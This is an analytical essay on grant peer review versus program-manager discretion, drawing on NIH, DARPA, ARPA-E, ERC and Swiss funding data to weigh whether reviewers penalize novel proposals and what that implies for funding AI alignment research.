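# Peer review, novelty and the judging of alignment research

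## How grants are chosen, and the argument over alignment research

In grant peer review, funders choose research proposals using scores or rankings from other researchers, before anyone has done the work. Most public funders of science rely on it. It resembles the refereeing of journal articles, except that grant reviewers have no finished result to inspect and must guess how the work will turn out from the plan, the budget and the applicants' record.

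Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, recount how American peer review of grants began in the 1940s at the Office of Naval Research. A grants manager with a proposal at the limits of his expertise would mail a copy to a colleague and telephone for advice, then make the decision himself. Political pressure on federal agencies later shifted some of the decision-making power from staff to reviewers. Defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence, while critics call it inefficient and conservative.

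In AI alignment research, a young field with fast-growing budgets, people disagree about whether to return grant decisions from peer reviewers to a single manager. Judging this dispute takes some familiarity with both procedures.

### A proposal before a panel

Suppose a university lab has designed a kind of wireless nerve implant that nobody has tried, and applies for a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the biggest public funder of research in the United States. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes what happens next. NIH sends the proposal to a panel of outside scientists, called a study section. At least three members read it closely. Each writes a critique and scores the proposal's likely overall impact from 1 (best) to 9, with further scores on separate criteria.

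These early scores determine whether the panel will discuss the implant. A study section normally discusses roughly the better-scoring half of its applications. To clear a backlog, NIH cut that share to about a third through the October 2026 round, according to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026). Applicants in the middle third get written critiques but no final score, and program staff may still recommend them for funding.

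If the implant application is chosen for discussion, the panel discusses it and then every voting member scores it, including those who wrote no critique. NIH averages the scores. According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, some applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings.

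Averaging gives no special weight to a champion, a reviewer who strongly supports a proposal that the others rate lower. For simplicity, suppose only three people vote on the implant, and a champion gives it a 1 while the others give it a 4 and a 5. Its average is 3.3, so it ranks behind a more conventional proposal that gets three 3s and averages 3.0.

Until recently, about half of NIH's institutes and centers set a funding line, the score or rank below which a funder normally rejects proposals (NIH calls this a "payline"). An institute could still turn down a proposal inside the line or fund one outside it. NIH (2025) announced that its institutes would stop relying on funding lines from January 2026. Staff now weigh reviewers' scores and critiques alongside the institute's priorities, its budget and the rest of its portfolio. They draft a funding plan, and the institute's director decides.

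In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further. Panels would score proposals as before, but even program staff would learn only whether a proposal was in the top quarter, the next quarter or the rest. NIH argues that scores discriminate imperfectly between proposals and that withholding them will "empower program officials". Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that staff without scores may build "undocumented, ad hoc shadow rankings" from the written critiques. NIH is famous for its panels, but it already leaves a good deal to its staff, and one complaint about the staff's judgment is that nobody else could follow it.

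### The same proposal before a program manager

A program manager works for a funder, choosing and overseeing projects in one area. The best-known funder built around program managers is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. Computing Community Consortium (2021) put the number of DARPA program managers at roughly 100, overseeing the work of thousands of researchers. They typically serve for less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Candidates send in a preliminary idea for a program, as DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* explains, and a new manager's main task is to develop a program as fast as possible.

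The funding process for the implant therefore starts before the lab has written anything. A manager becomes convinced that wireless nerve implants are feasible, defines the technical challenge and the milestones, and invites proposals. If no manager is interested in such implants, the lab may have nowhere to apply, however good its design. If one is, that manager may ask outside experts about the lab's proposal but, as Goldstein and Kearney note, is not obliged to follow their advice.

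The agency once chose projects even more informally. The Good Science Project quotes the historians Roland and Shiman on its computing office in the 1960s and 1970s, where a manager might call a researcher and ask whether he would like to do a project. Changes in contracting law later ended much of that informality.

The route is easiest to follow at ARPA-E, an agency that the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA, because ARPA-E also collects outside reviews. (It calls its program managers "program directors".) One of its early programs, in 2010, sought batteries for electric cars at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200, and paid ten teams out of a budget of $35 million. Turn the implant into an untried battery, then, and it goes through these steps:

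1. The lab sends a short concept paper, and outside experts review it.
2. ARPA-E encourages some of the applicants to write a full proposal.
3. A second set of reviewers scores the full proposal, usually from 1 to 5 (here 5 is the best), on its impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan.
4. The lab replies to the reviewers' comments.
5. The program director reads all of this and recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's head makes the formal selection and nearly always follows the recommendation.

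When one reviewer is enthusiastic about a proposal and two are doubtful, the program director receives the three opinions separately and may side with the enthusiast. Discretion here means the authority to fund a proposal against the reviewers' scores, or without reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney mainly study how directors used this discretion, which "What changes when one person decides" covers.

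ARPA-E deliberately keeps terms short. A program director on a three-year rotation cannot make a career there, so Goldstein and Kearney see no career incentive to build up a record of safe choices. But they also report that programs may face protests about transparency and fairness when they pass over their highest-scoring proposals.

### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, covers a wide range of topics. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant program called the Alignment Project, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first winners. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system whose reasoning people can more easily inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen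 Morris are studying rules and incentives around AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable.

Philanthropy is the largest source of outside money. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. Alignment receives only part of this money, though a growing part. One recent grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organization under Geoffrey Irving. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that rests partly on guesses, forecasts $350 million this year from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and no more than $100 million from anyone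 else.

Governments pay less. The Alignment Project's first round totaled £27 million, which combined public money with contributions from foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar program is unlikely in 2026. AI companies do their own alignment research and also support outside researchers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) lists fellowships at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own platform.

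These funders choose in different ways. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications and chose among them with something close to a panel. Staff first screened for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the quality of the team, which left 101 proposals. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted team had four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped to improve the proposal, and a panel independent of that sponsor made the final assessment. Coefficient Giving's process is much closer to DARPA's. A typical grant there needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. Judging by the sums involved, more alignment money now probably depends on the judgment of individual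 grantmakers than on panels.

### The argument and the counterargument

The case for giving program managers more power in this field has five premises.

1. Peer review marks down novel proposals.
2. Reviewers agree poorly with one another.
3. Alignment research lacks shared standards.
4. Peer review needs shared standards.
5. A capable individual can choose well without consensus.

Conclusion: funders of alignment research should empower program managers.

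Premises 1 and 2 are complaints about panels in any field, cancer research as much as AI. Premise 1 is that reviewers impose a novelty penalty, meaning they give a proposal a lower score for being novel, other things equal. A novel proposal may also be vaguer or less likely to work, and a reviewer who marks it down for those reasons is not penalizing novelty. "Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?" covers the experiments, and "Why novel proposals score lower" covers the possible causes.

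Premise 2 concerns reviewer agreement, or how closely different reviewers' scores for the same proposal match. If agreement is poor, a lab's chances depend partly on who happens to read its application. The average score could still be useful, since averaging is a standard way to reduce noise in measurements. The section "How far reviewers agree, and what their scores predict" therefore also covers predictive validity, meaning how well review scores forecast the research's later results.

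Premises 3 and 4 make the argument specific to alignment. Anyone ranking LawZero's system against Bergemann and Morris's economics and Silverstein and Ganguli's training method would need some idea of what counts as progress towards alignment. Premise 3 is that people in the field share no such idea, and "How far alignment research lacks shared standards" covers the evidence on this. Premise 4 draws heavily on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who would have called such a field preparadigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have a paradigm, a common stock of problems, methods and model solutions, so its schools disagree about what progress is. If panels can work without shared standards, the lack of such standards in alignment research is no objection to panels. "Does peer review need shared standards?" examines whether they can.

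Premise 5 moves from the faults of panels to the merits of program managers, and it only helps if one manager would choose better than the panel. Poor agreement among reviewers makes this harder to show, because a manager's opinion is one more expert opinion. There has to be some reason the manager's opinion is better than a reviewer's, perhaps that the manager has more time, sees the whole portfolio or has better incentives. The section "What changes when one person decides" covers the evidence.

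Someone who accepts all five premises might still prefer another remedy. One is a partial lottery, which funds proposals by random draw among those that reviewers have judged good enough. Another is a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal whatever the others think. The section "What the evidence supports" compares these with the remedy the argument proposes.

Opponents take over premise 3, that alignment research lacks shared standards, and add two of their own.

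6. A funder should hand its decisions to a program manager only if it can tell a good manager from a bad one.
7. Telling them apart takes shared standards for judging the projects that managers choose.

Conclusion: funders of alignment research cannot tell a good program manager from a bad one, and should not hand their decisions to one.

A manager might spend three years and $50 million on one approach and produce forty papers. If people in the field cannot agree whether the papers are progress, the funder does not know whether to hire a similar manager again. A panel at least records several opinions, so the funder can see who disagreed with the others.

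*The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article describes AI safety funders and researchers who often work, socialize and live together, so that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities. Praise for a manager from within this group would be weak evidence of the manager's ability.

Supporters of program managers can answer that premise 7 requires too much. They need only a judgment whose quality an outsider can later check with reasonable effort, and some judgments may meet that standard even in a field that agrees on little else. For example, a manager's prediction that a method will catch a flaw planted in a model is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of the research agenda. Supporters can also apply premise 6 to peer review, since somebody has to pick the reviewers too, and a funder who can't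 recognize a good manager may be no better at recognizing a good panel. "Can one person's judgment be checked?" examines premises 6 and 7.

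## Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Premise 1 of the case for program managers is that peer review marks down novel proposals. Economists have tested this with an experiment at an American medical school and with the records of funders in the United States, the European Union and Switzerland. Most of their results support the premise, but those from the largest dataset do not. The results differ partly because researchers define "novel" differently.

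### What counts as novel

A proposal is novel to the extent that it departs from existing work. Most researchers measure this using the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new things are new combinations of old ones. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) describe the variants of this approach in *The geography of novel and atypical research*. Some researchers look at combinations of a paper's subject keywords, others at the journals it cites or the chemicals it studies. Some count only combinations that have never occurred before, while others also count rare ones. The wireless nerve implant would be novel in this sense if no earlier article had dealt with both that nerve and that way of transmitting power.

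Measures like these are crude. A new theory about familiar things gets a low score for originality if it is stated in familiar words, while a pointless pairing of two topics gets a high one. Their advantage is that they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work or on anything that happens after it is written. A paper's impact, by contrast, depends on how other researchers receive it, sometimes many years later.

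Novelty is easy to confuse with four other properties that often accompany it:

- Risk is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, list several sources of it: nature may give an unwelcome answer, the team may fail to carry out the experiments, a rival may finish first, or colleagues may dislike the result.
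- Ambiguity is uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. A gambler at a roulette table knows the odds, but a lab building the first implant of its kind does not.
- Poor feasibility is a low chance of success, whatever the reason. A thoroughly conventional clinical trial is infeasible if the hospital sees too few patients to fill it.
- Disruptiveness concerns what happens after publication. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on.

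Azoulay and Greenblatt use two cases from medicine to distinguish novelty from risk. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, when doctors blamed stress and acid. The idea was highly novel but simple to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacterium himself to show that it inflamed the stomach. In the opposite case, other scientists thought Judah Folkman's early work on the growth of blood vessels in cancer was so uncertain and so hard to build on that few took it up for over a decade. By then, new work on the subject may no longer have been novel.

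### When a lower score is a mistake

Suppose a reviewer is scoring two proposals. Proposal A has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100 units of value to the funder, and proposal B has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 5. On average A yields 0.05 × 100 = 5 and B yields 0.80 × 5 = 4, so a funder that wants the most value for its money should prefer A, even though A will almost certainly fail. A reviewer who scores A below B because A will probably fail lowers the value the funder can expect, and it is fair to call the lower score a bias.

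Now suppose A's chance of success is only 3%. Its average yield drops to 3, and a reviewer who scores it below B is right. A breaks even with B at 4%, but neither reviewers nor the economists who study them can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance by reading a research plan. It is therefore much easier to show that novel proposals get lower scores than to show that they deserve better ones.

The right choice also depends on the funder's size. If a small foundation backs 20 proposals like A, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. Twenty proposals like B would give it about 16 modest results, so it might sensibly choose B. An agency like NIH has much less reason to be this cautious, and doing so can be a mistake, because its successes and failures average out over thousands of grants.

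The phrase "other things equal" raises a further difficulty. Novel projects may tend to turn out worse than they look on paper, for instance because nobody yet knows what usually goes wrong with them. A reviewer who noticed this could mark proposals down for being novel and be right on average. To show that this is a bias, one would need to know how novel projects turn out, including the ones that funders rejected, and hardly any funder has that information.

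### An experiment at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers redesigned part of a real grant competition for research on diseases of the hormone system at a research-intensive American medical school. In the first round, applicants submitted ideas and hypotheses rather than full projects, in about six pages. The 12 best proposals won $2,500 each, and their ideas were to form the basis of a second round with $1 million in seed grants.

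The call drew 150 proposals, and the team recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. These evaluators had published 101 papers each on average, and about a third had worked on the disease area. Each received 15 proposals at random, which made 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 evaluators per proposal. They worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and rated the impact of each from 1 (lowest) to 10.

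To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to label every proposal with terms from the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical articles. A typical proposal got 12 terms, which make 66 pairs. The team then checked which pairs had never appeared together in any of the 21 million articles in PubMed, the library's database. A proposal with 10 new pairs out of 66 would have a 15% share of new pairs. The team ranked the proposals by this share, from the 1st percentile (least novel) to the 100th (most novel).

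Other things equal, a proposal at the top of this ranking scored 2.67 points lower than one at the bottom. That is a big gap on a 10-point scale with an average score of 5.7, and it is about equal to the standard deviation of all the scores. The standard error was 0.64, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 points (two standard errors either way).

The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty. Evaluators seem to have liked some novelty but not a lot of it, so premise 1 is too simple as it stands.

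The 2.67 estimate depends on statistical adjustment, because the team could decide at random who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They had to compare different proposals and adjust for differences in topic, the author's publications and citations, the number of references and figures, and whether the text opened with an introduction. They had these details only for applicants from the host university, which cut the 2,130 pairs to 689. At 14 evaluators per proposal, that is only about 50 proposals. Since everyone reading the same proposal is judging the same level of novelty, the effective sample for this estimate is much smaller than 689.

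The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any, the gap between the most and least novel proposals was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that a hidden weakness of the novel proposals is unlikely to explain the penalty, because it generally grew as they adjusted for more factors. They think the novel proposals had other attractions that masked the penalty in the raw scores.

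That reading is reasonable, and adding further details about the authors' publication records barely changed the result (it went to 3.10). But an estimate that grows tenfold under adjustment depends on adjusting for the right things, and the adjustments here included separate terms for individual topics, which are hard to estimate well from some 50 proposals. An administrator at the school who looked only at the unadjusted scores would have seen almost no penalty.

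Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that evaluators were right to mark down very novel proposals because such work has lower expected results. Against this, they argue that the results of novel research vary more than those of ordinary research, so accurate evaluators would also have given novel proposals more varied scores, but the scores did not vary more. I would not put much weight on this argument, since evaluators who must give a single score can all give the same low one to a project whose outcome is very uncertain.

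The setting was also gentler than a real panel in some ways and harsher in others. The first-round prizes were small, and evaluators never discussed the proposals. Evaluators also didn't see applicants' names, so a famous applicant could not get the benefit of the doubt for a strange idea. The experiment is decent evidence that reviewers mark down very novel proposals, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong to do so.

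### Risk taking and renewal at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt had far more data but asked a less direct question. NIH does not normally let outside researchers see rejected applications or reviewers' scores, so they studied grants that NIH had already funded. The R01 is NIH's standard grant for a scientist who runs a lab, and when it ends the scientist can compete for another period of funding. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 103,164 R01 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed about 45% of them.

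They used the papers from each period to rate its risk taking in four ways. The table shows how far the renewal rates at the two ends of each scale were above or below the rate in the middle, in percentage points.

| Measure | What makes a grant count as risky | Bottom tenth of the scale | Top tenth of the scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Its papers range from heavily cited to hardly cited | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
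| Disruption | Later researchers cite its most disruptive paper but not that paper's sources | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Its papers pair keywords that the scientist had not paired in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Its papers pair keywords that appear in no other grant from the same study section that year | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

In the table, riskier grants did worse on every measure, and the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost. For disruption, most of the gap comes from a premium for the least disruptive work, and the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. Azoulay and Greenblatt call this a penalty for risk, but it is in large part a reward for safe work, although a scientist choosing between two projects would feel the same pressure either way.

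These are correlations, adjusted for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution, the study section and the year. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers from the grant shrinks some of the gaps but doesn't remove them. Panels might have been punishing scientists for straying from what they had promised to do, so Azoulay and Greenblatt looked separately at grants whose original application had already announced a change of direction. They found a penalty of about the same size.

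They also argue that the penalty is too large. Among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. If panels held risky and safe grants to the same standard, one would expect the renewed ones to do about equally well, so the better results of the risky grants suggest that they were held to a higher standard. On the extreme-outcomes measure, however, this advantage reverses after an adjustment for earlier productivity. The comparison is also between averages, whereas a difference in standards would show in the grants that were only just renewed. A few spectacular successes could raise the risky group's average even if the standard was the same for both groups.

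The penalty was also generally larger for scientists on their first R01 and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Azoulay and Greenblatt see this as another sign that the penalty is too large, because a funder has most to learn from a risky project when it knows little about the scientist. Some of these differences are imprecisely estimated, and those for academy members are based on few people.

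None of the four measures captures novelty, which Azoulay and Greenblatt measured separately. They counted a grant as novel if its papers used pairs of keywords that had first appeared together anywhere in PubMed within the previous three years. More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for riskier grants. The penalty for risk stayed about the same when novelty was added to the analysis.

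This counts against premise 1, because the sample is much larger than the one at the medical school and the reviewers were study sections making real funding decisions. But there are reasons to expect reviewers to judge novelty more favorably in renewals than in first applications. Everyone in the sample had already won a grant, so it omits novel projects that panels rejected at the start. It also omits grants that produced no papers. And a panel considering a renewal can read what the first few years produced, so in the earlier example it would already know whether proposal A was one of the 5%.

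The measure also defines novelty loosely, so a lab that joined a two-year-old trend would count as novel, though the result holds when Azoulay and Greenblatt narrow the window to a single year. Renewals also face milder competition, since about 35% of applications to renew such grants succeeded in 2015, against 16% of applications for new ones. So the NIH data show that study sections don't dislike novelty as such, but the data don't rule out a penalty on novel plans that have no results yet.

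One part of the result still supports critics of peer review. For grants that changed direction or stood out from their peers, the risk penalty was larger when the research was also more novel. The two other measures showed no clear difference.

### Applicants with a novel record

Two European studies use first-time applications, but they measure whether the applicant had published novel work before, not how novel the proposal was.

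The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 with the declared aim of funding "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan sampled 10,036 applications from the ERC's first seven years, across all fields, for *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). A panel of about 15 scientists first screens 100 to 200 short proposals, along with the applicants' CVs, and passes a little over a fifth of the proposals. Outside experts then review the full versions, and about half of those proposals win a grant.

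Veugelers and colleagues measured novelty using the journals in each paper's reference list. A paper scores highly if it cites two journals that nobody had cited together before, and the score rises the further apart the journals are. An applicant counted as novel if at least one of their papers from the previous five years scored in the top 1% for its field and year. Earlier work by Wang and others had found that such papers are more likely to become highly cited and also to end up among the least cited, so Veugelers and colleagues treat them as a sign of risk taking. The title of the journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), uses the more accurate word, "novel".

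Applicants to the European Research Council (ERC) with a novel record were less likely to win a grant, and the penalty was larger for early-career applicants than for established ones. It also held among applicants who had a paper in the top 1% by citations, so it wasn't limited to people whose novel work had failed to attract attention. The ERC reminds its panels at an introductory meeting that its mission is high risk and high gain, but one panel member later advised applicants in an interview not to "be fooled by the ERC adage".

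The later work of rejected applicants may matter as much. Early-career researchers who were rejected at the second stage then did less novel work than before. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these researchers had learned that panels don't reward novelty. If so, a penalty in one competition reduces the number of novel proposals in the next, and no study of submitted proposals will show this.

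A reply in Science|Business, a news service on research policy, defended the ERC's panels. It cited projects such as a prototype quantum internet and argued that ERC grantees perform well compared with the overall research community. They very likely do, but only about one applicant in ten wins an ERC grant, so panels could choose grantees who are much better than the average researcher and still pass over some of the best candidates. The panels' workload is a more useful defense, or at least an excuse. According to an earlier report in Science|Business, the study describes panels so overwhelmed with proposals that they take short cuts. A panel member with 150 CVs to read may never notice how novel anyone's papers are, and may just prefer the applicant with the better-known journals. Novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors and to gather citations slowly, so this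 habit would unintentionally penalize novelty.

The Swiss study is much smaller and gives more detail. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, analyzed all 255 applications made between 2008 and 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss National Science Foundation program that supports teams seeking breakthroughs. Outside experts rate each proposal, and then a committee that knows who the applicants are gives it a final grade from 1 to 6 (the best).

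Ayoubi and colleagues classed scientists as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published an article citing two journals that nobody had cited together before. To exclude pointless pairings, they also required at least 20 other articles to repeat the combination within the next five years. Their novel scientists are therefore people whose new combination was taken up by others, though the committee often could not have known that yet.

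Applications led by a novel scientist got grades 0.70 points lower (standard error 0.35) and were 31 percentage points less likely to win funding, after adjustment for the team's publications, citations, earlier grants and the sum requested. The unadjusted funding gap was smaller, with 29% of these applications winning funding against 47% of the others. Only about 35 of the 255 applications had a novel leader, and roughly 10 of those won funding, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably.

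The share of novel scientists in a team also mattered. Teams in which they made up no more than a third of the members faced no penalty, but teams in which they made up more than two thirds were 32 percentage points less likely to be funded than teams with none. Similarly, evaluators at the medical school marked down only the most novel proposals. Novel teams may also have divided opinion, since novel scientists made up on average 24% of the members in teams with the worst grade and 22% in teams with the best, but only 11% to 13% in teams with grades 3 to 5.

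Ayoubi and colleagues also found that, among comparable Swiss researchers, novel scientists were about 15% more likely to apply to the competition. This doesn't support the worry that novel scientists give up on such funders, at least among the senior scientists Sinergia targets, while the ERC results suggest that younger novel scientists adapt after a rejection.

Both studies measure the novelty of applicants' past papers rather than of their proposals. Someone with one very unusual paper may apply with a routine project, and panels may be reacting to something else about such applicants, for example that they work across several fields and have less depth in any one of them. Still, the two studies agree despite using different funders and somewhat different definitions, and both are evidence against the medical school result being due to chance in a sample of 50 proposals.

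Veugelers and colleagues review evidence from other funders, which is patchier. In a French program for new areas of research, scientists with a record of novel research applied more often but were no more likely to win funding. Among more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council, those that combined more fields, or fields further apart, were less likely to be funded, though combining fields is only a rough measure of novelty.

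The most relevant case for the argument over program managers is a former National Science Foundation program of small grants for high-risk research, in which program officers chose projects without outside reviewers. In their 2013 evaluation, Wagner and Alexander found that the officers used only a small part of the money available, even though many of the projects they funded had transformative results. Program officers, like panels, can therefore be reluctant to back unusual research.

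### Finished papers

Reviewers of finished papers seem to treat novelty differently. Teplitskiy and others (2022) studied manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that the more novel ones were, if anything, more likely to be accepted. If peer reviewers were generally averse to new ideas, that should have shown up there too.

Journal referees have an easier job than grant reviewers, however, because the experiment is over and they can look at the data. The project's original risk of failure no longer matters, and most projects that failed never became manuscripts. If 100 labs each try something with a 5% chance of success, journals will mostly see papers from the roughly five that succeeded, and those papers are both novel and good. A grant panel would have seen all 100 plans and had no way to pick out those five.

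So journals can welcome novelty while grant panels mark it down, and the same scientists may be reviewing for both. The favorable treatment of novel grants at renewal fits this pattern. The ERC and Swiss results fit it less well, because applicants there did worse even though their novel papers were already in print when the panels met. One possible reason is that papers that break new ground take longer to gather citations, and these were at most a few years old.

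### How strong the case for premise 1 is

Premise 1 is probably true, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually claim. Reviewers appear to mark down very novel proposals that have no results yet, and to prefer applicants whose recent record is more conventional. There is little sign that they dislike moderate novelty. The medical school's evaluators rewarded it, the Swiss committee did not penalize teams in which at most a third of the members were novel scientists, and NIH study sections favored it at renewal.

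The evidence is weaker on the size of the penalty. The only estimate for proposals themselves comes from about 50 of them in one field of medicine, and the estimated penalty is close to zero without statistical adjustment. Larger studies would help, but NIH and most other funders would first have to give researchers access to their files on rejected applications. None of the studies covers AI alignment, where measuring novelty by new pairs of keywords might not work well because so much of the vocabulary is recent.

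The weakest step in the argument is the inference that reviewers who mark down novel proposals are making a mistake. Premise 1 counts against panels only if reviewers mark these proposals down by more than their lower chance of success warrants. The best evidence that they do is the patent citations at NIH, but it concerns risk in grant renewals rather than novelty in new proposals. A supporter of program managers can fairly say that panels are cautious about the most unusual proposals. It is plausible that they are too cautious, especially for funders large enough to absorb many failures, but nobody has yet shown this for new proposals.

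## Why novel proposals score lower

Novel proposals can be disadvantaged in three ways. A reviewer reading alone may misjudge them, a panel may lose information when it combines its members' opinions, and applicants who expect a poor reception may never submit their boldest ideas. Giving the decision to a program manager removes only the panel. The manager may still misjudge a proposal, and applicants must still persuade the manager before they have any results. How much a manager would help therefore depends on how much of the penalty comes from the panel.

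### One reviewer's judgment

In the medical school experiment, the evaluators scored alone and never learned what anyone else thought, so committee discussion can't explain why the most novel proposals there scored low.

Boudreau and colleagues attribute the lower scores to bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited knowledge and attention and therefore judge hard questions with mental shortcuts. Experienced researchers know their own field in detail and can quickly tell what problems a familiar kind of plan will run into. When they extrapolate beyond that field, their judgment can be less accurate than a simple statistical formula. An evaluator reading about the wireless nerve implant might think of the troubles of wired ones, such as infection where the wire passes through the skin, and mark the proposal down for a problem it doesn't have.

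The experiment also showed that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The researchers measured closeness by comparing each proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about one point lower on the 10-point scale than the most distant ones. Because the researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, differences between the proposals can't explain this gap. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that evaluators need expertise to spot a proposal's flaws but not to see its promise.

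On this account reviewers mark down familiar work because they know a lot about it and very novel work because they know too little. An explanation that covers both is rather flexible, and Boudreau and colleagues arrived at it largely by eliminating others:

- Evaluators might be protecting their own interests. Then a proposal that was both novel and close to an evaluator's own work should have suffered most, as a direct competitor. The scores showed no such pattern, and evaluators behaved much alike whatever their seniority.
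- Novel proposals might simply be harder to judge. In that case their scores should have scattered more widely around the same average. Instead the average fell and the scatter stayed the same.
- Evaluators might dislike ambiguity, meaning odds that nobody can state. The data fit this explanation for novelty, and Boudreau and colleagues regard it as compatible with their own.

The difference between misreading and dislike of ambiguity matters to a funder because a better explanation of the implant would help a reviewer who has misread it, but might not help one who dislikes unknown odds. The experiment can't separate the two, since nobody recorded what the evaluators were thinking.

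In either case, adding reviewers wouldn't correct the low scores. Suppose every reviewer scores very novel proposals 1 point too low and makes random errors of about 2 points. The average of 16 reviewers has a random error of only about 0.5 points (2 divided by the square root of 16), but it is still 1 point too low. A manager who thinks like these reviewers would also score the proposals 1 point too low, with a random error of about 2 points, so a manager needs something the reviewers lack to do better.

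Conversation with applicants might reduce the penalty for novelty, though Boudreau and colleagues' experiment did not test this. Their evaluators could not ask about the proposals, whereas a manager worried that a wire will cause infection can call the lab and learn in five minutes that there is no wire. This should reduce misreading. But if experts mark down work close to their own because they see more of its flaws, a manager who studies a proposal closely will find more flaws too. The manager would also know who is applying, which might favor famous labs and good talkers.

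A manager also has a portfolio. Proposal A in the earlier example had a 5% chance of a result worth 100. A reviewer who scores it by itself sees a probable failure, while a manager who backs many such projects can expect a few successes. That should make the manager less afraid of failure, but the manager can still misread a proposal. If the manager mistakes the 5% chance for 1%, the proposal seems to be worth 1 instead of 5 and doesn't get funded.

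Choosing a manager with a taste for risk may help a funder less than one would expect. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked experienced reviewers to score proposals based on invented critiques that varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. Risk-tolerant reviewers did not score differently from the others, although generally lenient reviewers did. Real proposals might produce different results, but a funder should probably judge candidates by what they have backed before, not by how bold they say they are.

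### Pooling the scores

Suppose four reviewers score two proposals from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). The first proposal gets 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the second gets 10, 9, 3 and 1. The first wins with an average of 6 to the second's 5.75. If the harshest reviewer had given the second proposal a 2, the two would have tied.

Whether the better proposal got the higher average depends on why the reviewers disagreed. If all four were estimating the same thing with random errors, 5.75 is the best available estimate and the spread is just noise. But if the two enthusiasts knew something that the others didn't, averaging obscured it. The answer also depends on the scale. If each extra point stood for a doubling of the project's value, so that a 6 meant 64 units and a 10 meant 1,024, the average value would be 64 for the first proposal and about 387 for the second.

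Averaging scores doesn't in itself penalize disagreement among reviewers, but when the scale has a top score, a proposal that divides them can hardly reach the highest averages. A proposal with three 10s and a 1 averages 7.75 and ranks below one with four 8s.

NIH panels average their members' scores in this way. In the working paper *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether researchers would do the same. They asked 313 biomedical scientists with NIH grants to rank sets of four projects for funding, each with a real title and abstract and 30 invented reviewer scores. The scientists cared mostly about the average score, but they also preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

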